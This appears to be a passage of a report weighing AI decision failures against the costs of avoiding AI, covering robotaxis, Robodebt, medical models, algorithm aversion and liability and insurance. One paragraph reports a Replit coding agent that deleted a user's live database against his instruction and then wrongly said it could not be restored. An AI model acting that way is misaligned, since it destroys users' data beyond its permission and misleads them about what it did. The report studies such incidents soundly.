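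Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because they had passed buses stopped with their lights flashing. Federal investigators are now asking whether the fix failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, The Straits Times reports.

### Benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

The best-known failure in public administration, Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not involve AI. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. The government's computers divided each annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated differences from the reported income as undeclared income.

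Suppose a woman claims benefits while unemployed for the first half of the year, then earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging her income over the whole year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she was claiming benefits. The government then demands money back from her, although she reported her income correctly.

Before Robodebt, officials had investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. People could appeal, and from 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The government accepted the rulings for the individuals concerned but kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the federal court.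 By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt automated a fixed formula with no statistical or learned model, so it falls outside the definition of an AI decision system that this report has used so far. Officials only had to ask for the payslips, so more accurate AI would not have been the remedy.

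In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learned model from 2013 onward to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show why a score was high, so it was hard for them to notice that the model was giving foreigners higher scores.

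People did most of the damage, after the selection. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefits back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small error such as a missing signature. It also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. There were tens of thousands of victims, and the model cannot account for all of them, because some came to the authority's attention through ordinary investigations of childcare agencies. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data.

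### A sepsis alert and a deleted database

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company published a large test.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a study of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. At an alert threshold within the company's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

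Patients the model missed did not necessarily go untreated, because doctors were looking after them anyway and recognised many of the cases themselves. The model picked up only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics. So the main problem was that the model added little to what the staff already did while taking up a lot of their attention. In 2022 Epic released a revised version instead of withdrawing the model, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

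Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can do damage quickly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

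Lemkin was the human fallback, and unlike Uber's operator he was paying attention. But his instruction was only text, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from deleting the database before he approved it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on a person reacting in time.

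### Rare situations, confident errors and repeated faults

People often blame AI failures on situations too unusual for anyone to have prepared the system for. This explanation fits Cruise best, but even a collision like Cruise's would not be very rare for a large fleet. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, according to the California State Assembly. At Cruise's estimated rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 to 6 such collisions.

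The explanation doesn't fit the other driving cases. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. Road construction is common too. In public administration, people whose income changes during the year are the people one would expect to claim unemployment benefits. The designers had failed to provide for common situations, which is less excusable but easier to test for in advance.

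Confident errors were more common. Cruise's software acted on its wrong classification of the collision without waiting for anyone, and Robodebt sent out demands without any measure of uncertainty. Uber's software did show signs of uncertainty, because its classification of an object as a vehicle or something else changed several times in three seconds. But it treated each new classification as a fresh start, and nothing in the design used the repeated changes to warn the operator.

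Automated systems also repeat their errors in a way that individual people don't. If 1,000 human drivers approach a confusing road closure, each with an independent 1% chance of driving into it, about 10 will do so, and very rarely more than 20. If 1,000 identical automated cars approach it instead, with a 1% chance that the closure is of a kind their software misreads, there is a 99% chance that none of them enters and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but the worst plausible outcome is far worse with the automated cars. Real cars are not identical, since they see a closure from different angles and in different traffic, but seven Waymo cars did enter closed lanes on the same day.

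Shared software also has the advantage that a company can correct every car at once. Waymo updated its whole freeway fleet between 16 and 29 June, and no authority could retrain thousands of human drivers in two weeks. But a quick update helps only if it works, as the closures in the autumn show. Waymo had already put its cars back on the freeway when it found out that the June update had not worked.

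Human fallback failed for a different reason in each case, so each needs a different remedy. Cruise's remote staff were too late because the car did not wait for them. In Tempe, the operator had enough time to act but wasn't watching the road, and the alarm came too late to help her. Robodebt's appeals tribunal had plenty of time and reached the right answer, but the government ignored what its rulings implied for everyone else. Giving human overseers more warning might have saved Herzberg, but it would not have helped the Australians affected by Robodebt.

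### Which failures changed adoption

Some effects on adoption are easy to establish because a regulator ordered them. Cruise could not carry passengers in California after October 2023 because the state had suspended its permit, and a state order also keeps Waymo's cars off California's freeways. Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides elsewhere, but it did so right after the California order.

California punished Cruise for its lack of openness as well as for the crash, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Waymo received a milder penalty for more incidents, perhaps because it had hurt nobody, or because regulators had no similar complaint about its honesty. The two companies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each factor mattered.

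The Cruise crash also didn't turn California against robotaxis in general, since Waymo later expanded there. The number of companies with a permit to test self-driving cars with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to the California State Assembly. Companies also leave because they run out of money or merge with others, so the drop isn't necessarily due to the accidents.

The effect of these failures on public attitudes is mostly assumed. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose by 10 percentage points between late 2017 and April 2018. Herzberg's death is the obvious explanation, but the polls can't separate its effect from that of a crash five days later, in which a Tesla using its driver-assistance system killed its driver. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal had clear political consequences, but nobody has shown that they made people less willing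 to accept AI from a hospital or an employer. Robodebt didn't use AI, so it would be an odd reason for such a change.

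## The view that holding back is a costly mistake

Critics of the reluctance to use AI think it harms many more people than Uber's test car and Robodebt did. These include patients whose doctors missed a disease that software would have caught, and people who died in crashes that a driverless car would have avoided. Nobody can identify these people, as investigators could with those harmed by the car and Robodebt. The critics argue that algorithms often decide better than people on average, and that anyone choosing between the two should pick whichever is expected to do less harm. But people abandon the better method after seeing it make a mistake, and the critics conclude that this reluctance wastes money and leads to avoidable deaths.

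### Formulas against experts

The evidence that algorithms decide better than people is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

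That also means that the formula had no large lead in more than half of the studies, but experts rarely had one either. Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula was almost always at least as good as the experts. Even a formula that only ties with an expert is attractive, because it costs almost nothing to run.

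Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. Suppose a formula and an admissions officer give the same weight, on average, to grades, test scores and interviews. Students are hard to predict, which gives both a typical error of 10 points. But the officer's rating of the same file also varies by about 5 points, depending on her mood or on which file she read just before. If the two errors are independent, her typical error is √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 points, 12% more than the formula's, even though she understands the applicants just as well.

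These comparisons tested ways to combine information that people had often gathered. For example, a formula can use an interviewer's rating, but a person still has to conduct the interview.

Newer AI sometimes beats professionals by far more than 10%. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before making a diagnosis. At its most accurate setting it got 85.5% of the cases right, while 21 experienced British and American doctors averaged 20% on a sample of the cases. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, and the journal picks unusual cases. So the test is good evidence that AI can solve medical puzzles that defeat most doctors, but weak evidence about how it would do with ordinary patients,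 most of whom have a common condition or no illness.

### Choosing whichever does less harm

Suppose a doctor seriously harms 5 patients in every 10,000 and an AI system harms 3. Over a million decisions, the doctor harms 500 people and the AI 300. A health service that refuses the AI because it harms people lets 200 more people be harmed. Those 200 are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them among the 500, whereas any of the AI's 300 victims could appear in a news story about the AI.

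Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an American road safety group, applies this reasoning to cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

People care about more than the total, however. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every one of the 10,000 is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars, and thinks it would have good reason to. His example shows that a lower total isn't enough if the harm shifts to people who were safer before. It doesn't justify refusing a system that makes everybody safer,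 and Koopman doesn't want to wait for perfection before allowing cars that meet all his conditions.

### Five experiments on abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the main source of the claim that people drop a good algorithm after seeing it err. It reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. In the other two, online workers estimated where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of information.

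In every study except Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- people in the human condition saw a person's practice forecasts and the correct answers;
- people in the model condition saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers;
- people in the model-and-human condition saw both sets of forecasts and the correct answers;
- people in the control condition saw none of this.

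Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. In Study 1 that person was the participant, and the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth. Study 4 used the same bonus rule, but the person was someone who had taken part in Study 1. In the airline studies, 3a and 3b, the choice covered a single forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and varied the payment rule.

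The model was the better choice every time. The table gives the average errors in the practice round of the model-and-human condition and the average bonus each choice would have earned.

| Study | Participants | Forecast | Model's error | Human's error | Bonus with model | Bonus with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' success | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | $1.78 | $1.38 |
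| 2 | 206 | Students' success | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' success | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | $1.79 | $1.38 |

Human forecasts therefore had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90% to 97% more for airline passengers.

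In all four studies that compared the conditions, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in the model-and-human condition, or 83%, had seen the model beat the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in Study 3a the difference could easily have been due to chance. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

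Wanting a perfect forecast doesn't fully explain why some participants rejected the model. In Study 3b, participants in every condition rated the model as more likely than themselves to get a state exactly right. Among those who thought the model had the better chance of perfection, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had, a real but modest effect.

Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the control condition of Study 3b, people expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could manage only 6. Those who had watched it perform expected between 15 and 16, which was still much too high. The model for students was also unimpressive. It was off by about 23 percentiles on average, while someone who always guessed the 50th percentile would be off by 25 if the students were spread evenly. Participants were right to think it a mediocre forecaster,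 but they were wrong to prefer people who were worse.

In Study 1, the mistake of choosing oneself over the model also cost only 40 cents on average, and some people may happily pay that to back their own judgement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in Study 4, where the alternative to the model was a stranger. But participants seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, which suggests that aversion may be stronger when the algorithm would replace people's own judgement.

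Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might have stuck with the model if it had outperformed humans by a much wider margin, and that some participants rejected it without seeing it err. Later researchers have also questioned how general the effect is. The five studies show that people can see an algorithm outperform a human and still reject it, but none of the forecasts could hurt anyone, so the studies don't show how people would choose if a mistake could kill someone.

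Dietvorst and colleagues also point out that people will be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Hiding errors would be a terrible way to win acceptance for AI that makes unsafe decisions, because people can't correct errors they never see.

### What waiting for safer cars could cost

The best-known estimate of the deaths caused by reluctance comes from the RAND Corporation report *The Enemy of Good*, summarised in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In the report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies. One lets people buy self-driving cars as soon as the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other makes everybody wait until the cars are nearly perfect.

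In the main example of early release, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, buyers trust them more and they reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, which is 520,000 fewer than with early release.

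It may seem odd that releasing worse cars saves more people. A simplified version of the calculation helps to explain it:

lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × the cars' share of miles × how much safer they are.

If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, self-driving cars that drive 5% of miles and are 10% safer would save 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 200 lives a year. Cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer would save 28,800. The early cars therefore save very few people themselves. Early release saves more lives overall because drivers take decades to replace their cars, and releasing early starts that process 20 years sooner. RAND also assumes that the cars learn from driving, so wide use makes them safer faster. This fits the timing of the savings. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*,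 the report found that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. The same model produced all 500 scenarios, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

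The inputs they list don't include public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She therefore thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Four months after RAND published this, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.

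The argument only supports releasing cars that are already safer than human drivers, not more dangerous cars that might learn to be safer. Applying it therefore requires knowing how safe a car is compared with a human driver, and RAND admitted in 2017 that there was no accepted way to find out.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the company's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer injury crashes in total. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, so they don't seem to be protecting passengers at the expense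 of people outside, as Koopman feared some might.

Comparing the two kinds of driver fairly is difficult because Waymo has to report even minor crashes to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. For the human side of the comparison, the company uses police records for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

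Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Independent researchers have reached a similar result in a different way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, through 2024, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read every Waymo crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. This left 64 crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

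The choice of benchmark matters a lot in individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes estimated unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes that police recorded, across the whole urban area. By their measure, Waymo's injury crash rate is still 76% lower than the human rate, but its overall crash rate is only 35% lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven too little there for this to mean much.

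Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers its injury rate without making it drive more safely. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was also 82% lower. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

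Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show reliably whether its cars prevent deaths, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile. Going by the human death rate in the IIHS study, people driving the same 271.3 million miles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo has therefore not published a separate comparison for deaths.

A lower rate than the human average is also a modest standard. That average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still the right comparison for the argument about waiting, because a robotaxi replaces the driving that people actually do. Someone who would otherwise be driven by a sober, attentive friend gains less than the average comparison suggests.

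RAND assumed that self-driving cars would need wide use to become much safer, but Waymo achieved an 82% reduction in injury crashes on the streets it serves with a fleet of only a few thousand. This weakens RAND's case for selling mediocre cars early so that they can improve, but it strengthens the case for spreading good ones quickly, because each mile driven by a person instead of one of these cars now carries a larger avoidable risk.

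Waymo credits its remote staff with part of its ability to expand safely, so the figures are evidence for cars with some human help available rather than for AI deciding entirely alone.

### New conditions and new kinds of AI

An average from past driving may not hold in new conditions. Koopman argues that any change of software, equipment or territory can make past results a worse guide to future ones. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. A regulator who applied the 82% figure to freeways would have been relying on evidence from other kinds of road. The figure also pools many versions of the software, so a faulty update could make the whole fleet more dangerous while barely changing the long-run average.

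Defenders of AI can accept this and keep most of their argument. Human drivers don't have a perfect record in new conditions either, and a company can introduce its cars gradually, watch the crash rate and withdraw them where it rises. California did something similar when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving in the cities. Refusing to let the cars onto streets where they have driven safely for years is much harder to defend. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system of crash reports isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's good results are no reason to trust them.

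There is a bigger difference between the formulas in the old studies of prediction and the AI agents that companies now use. Meehl's formulas took a few facts and produced a prediction. Such a formula can badly misjudge an applicant, but it can't do anything else, so its designers know the worst that can happen. Replit's agent could take a vast number of actions, including deleting a customer's database. An agent built on a language model may also lack the formula's great advantage, consistency, because such models can answer the same question differently when someone rewords it or asks again.

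The 136 studies therefore provide little evidence about whether to let an agent act alone. Even the Microsoft test measured only whether a diagnosis was correct, in cases where a wrong answer could do no damage. A hospital that wants an agent to change prescriptions would need to compare the agent with its own staff on that task, and to assess both how often the agent makes mistakes and how badly the worst ones could harm patients.

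## The view that holding back is reasonable

A hospital could test an AI agent against its own staff, find that the agent makes fewer mistakes, and still have good reasons to wait. The AI may fail in ways that an average doesn't show, for example by making the same mistake everywhere on the same day. The hospital may also have to answer for the AI's mistakes on worse terms than for its doctors', which would be a concern even if the AI were clearly safer for patients. Removing the legal risk would not resolve the worry about how the AI fails.

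### Rare and severe errors

An AI that makes fewer errors than a person can still be more dangerous if its errors are more serious. In the Danish chest X-rays, for example, the software's misses were more severe than the radiologists' when both missed equally many. But AI errors aren't always more severe. By Waymo's count, its cars' advantage over human drivers is larger for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone than for injury crashes in general. Someone who refuses a system because of its severe errors therefore needs evidence about that system.

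### Many copies with one fault

Shared faults are more typical of software. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* contrasts an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a bad chatbot answer, which may reach thousands. Buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection, because different models can make the same mistakes. Researchers who compared more than 350 language models in 2025 found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

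Whether it matters that errors arrive together depends on who has to deal with them. Suppose two systems each decide a million cases a year and make an average of 10 serious errors a year. The first system's errors occur independently, so it makes about 10 in a typical year and more than 20 only about once in 600 years. The second usually makes none, but each year it has a 1% chance of a hidden fault causing 1,000 errors at once.

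An individual patient has no reason to prefer either system, because her own risk is 10 in a million with both. A health service does have a reason, if it can't cope with 1,000 victims at once. Suppose it can properly treat up to 100 a year, and an error does 1 unit of harm if the victim gets treatment and 5 units if not. Then the expected harm per year is

- 10 × 1 = 10 units with scattered errors;
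- 1% × (100 × 1 + 900 × 5) = 46 units with clustered errors.

The clustered errors do 4.6 times as much harm, although there are no more of them on average. If the service could treat all 1,000 victims, the expected harm would be 10 units either way. Someone might then prefer the clustered system, since it harms nobody in 99 years out of 100. Preferring scattered errors is therefore rational when a large batch does more damage per error than a small one, for example by overwhelming a hospital or bankrupting the company that owes compensation.

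Insurers are in this position too. If an insurer pays $1 million for each error, it expects to pay $10 million a year for either system. A reserve of $20 million would cover the scattered errors in all but one year in 600, but the clustered ones could cost $1 billion. Kevin Kalinich, who works on cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, made the same point about real AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once.

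We also learn less from a good record when a system's errors are clustered. The system in the example has a 90% chance of going ten years without a serious error. If its yearly chance of disaster were ten times higher, it would still have a 35% chance. Ten clean years are therefore only weak evidence that the system is the safer of the two.

One advantage of clustered errors is that someone may be able to stop them partway. If the operator noticed the fault and switched the system off after 50 errors, the average would fall to 1% × 50 = 0.5 errors a year, far fewer than the 10 scattered ones. This works for errors that people notice quickly, such as wrong fares on an airline's website, but not for mammograms that software has wrongly cleared, because the operator might not find out for years.

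### Unfamiliar conditions

AI can also do worse when conditions differ from those in its training, as Waymo's cars did at freeway closures. In 2018, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained software to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested it on images from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, it did significantly worse on those images than on new ones from the hospitals where it had trained. The software could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of them. It could therefore score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

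The software is old by now, and two of the five comparisons showed no significant drop. But a hospital can't tell in advance whether it will see one. This uncertainty is a good reason to demand a trial on the hospital's own patients, and another when it replaces its scanners, but not to refuse software that has already passed such a trial.

### What one absurd error tells an outsider

A blatant mistake is an error that even someone with little expertise confidently recognises. Someone who can audit a system doesn't need to judge it by one such mistake, because she can count all its errors, but most people can't audit a system. Even Mosaic Insurance, which sells specialist cover for AI-enhanced software, has declined to insure the risks of large language models and called them "a black box", Tom's Hardware reports. Ordinary people reason similarly. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*,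 Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people which of two fictional systems they would trust more and why, and identified a "black box" rationale as one of four lines of reasoning in their answers.

For an outsider, a blatant mistake can be strong evidence that an AI system is unsound. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Sound systems make a blatant mistake in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and unsound ones in 1 of every 500. She uses the system 100 times and sees a blatant mistake. The chance of this is about 1% with a sound system and 18% with an unsound one, so she should be about 95% confident that it is unsound.

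Suppose instead that she reads about the mistake in the news, after the system has made a million decisions. A sound system would have made about 100 blatant mistakes by then, and an unsound one about 2,000. Journalists could find one to write about in either case, so the story should leave her roughly where she started, at 50%. Many people know AI's absurd errors mainly from such stories, which makes this part of their reluctance harder to defend.

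The calculation also assumes that systems that make more obvious mistakes make more hidden ones. This is reasonable for people, since a radiologist who couldn't find the heart on an X-ray would be unlikely to spot a small tumour. But AI abilities are much more uneven. Language models that solved difficult mathematics problems have miscounted the letters in a word, so an absurd error may reflect only an isolated gap. The same unevenness means that success on hard cases doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, so the outsider should also be more cautious about trusting an AI on the basis of impressive results.

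### Who pays for the error

Even if an AI is safer, a company can lose money by using it. Take the doctor from the previous section who seriously harms 5 patients in every 10,000, and the AI that harms 3. Each victim claims €100,000 from the clinic. The clinic's insurer pays 90% of a claim over a doctor's error and nothing over an AI's. For every 10,000 decisions, the clinic itself then pays

- 5 × €10,000 = €50,000 if doctors decide;
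- 3 × €100,000 = €300,000 if the AI decides.

The clinic has a sound financial reason to refuse the AI, and two more patients are seriously harmed as a result. So liability can make reluctance reasonable for the organisation even when it is bad for everyone else.

Companies that try to blame their software have had little success in court. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that Moffatt could apply up to 90 days after the date of the ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that correctly ruled out applications after the trip. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt took the case to an online small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

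In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

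The case gets more attention than its importance warrants. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's ruling, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used AI. Companies are also normally responsible for what their employees tell customers, so a wrong answer from a chatbot costs no more than the same answer from a call centre, unless the chatbot gives it to more people. But the ruling suggests that a company can't deny responsibility for the information its software gives customers.

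A regional court in Munich held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with search results (LG München I, 2026). When people searched for a publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview's answer was yes, and it associated the publisher with unrelated companies. PPC Land reports that none of the web pages cited in the overview made this association, and the first didn't mention the publisher at all.

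Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the sources. The court replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse making it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check them all. It treated the text as Google's own statement. On 28 May 2026 it barred Google from repeating most of the claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law doesn't require the victim to prove Google was at fault to get such an order.

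Google has some reason to hope for a different result. The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. The publishers had complained to Google, which did not correct the text, and the court left open whether a duty to check might begin only with such a complaint. A few days later, a Berlin court treated AI answers as just a new format for search results. But The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* explains that this was a perfume company's trademark case, and that the AI had apparently summarised its sources fairly accurately. The two rulings are therefore compatible in principle.

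Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that any company that uses a generative system to deal with the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That is slightly overstated while the Berlin ruling stands, but a related case from Hamm can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question. Until then, a cautious company has reason to plan for the stricter view.

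### Insurers that exclude AI

A company can accept liability if it can insure against it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. WR Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

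Many other insurers have since prepared to do the same. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a review of state records found 4,078 filings of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. The broadest form excludes claims for injuries and property damage. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose cover for a later claim.

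A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. The company behind the review also sells insurance. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout as limited so far. Software that only sorts mammograms may fall outside an exclusion for generative AI, though some insurers define AI broadly enough to include other automated decision-making.

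The exclusions also don't show that AI is more dangerous than the people it replaces. Insurers avoid risks they can't estimate, including ones that later turn out to be small. Lawsuits involving AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the insurance broker Gallagher in Insurance Journal (2026). But most of the litigation so far has been about matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to shareholders, and comparatively little has involved an AI injuring someone.

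Some cyber insurers, by contrast, have begun to cover AI explicitly, although a policy worth $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that from January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will sell small American businesses a separate policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or produce unsafe output. Losses that hit many customers at once remain the hardest to insure. Chubb, for example, covers certain AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause widespread ones. A company that shares an AI supplier with many others may therefore have no cover for a failure that affects them all.

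### Radiologists before mock juries

Doctors worry about personal blame as well as money. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusted an AI's judgement about a patient who then died by suicide. The interviewee thought the death would still be "the psychiatrist's fault" because the doctor is supposed to oversee the AI.

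Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following an AI's advice is often the safer choice legally. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors.

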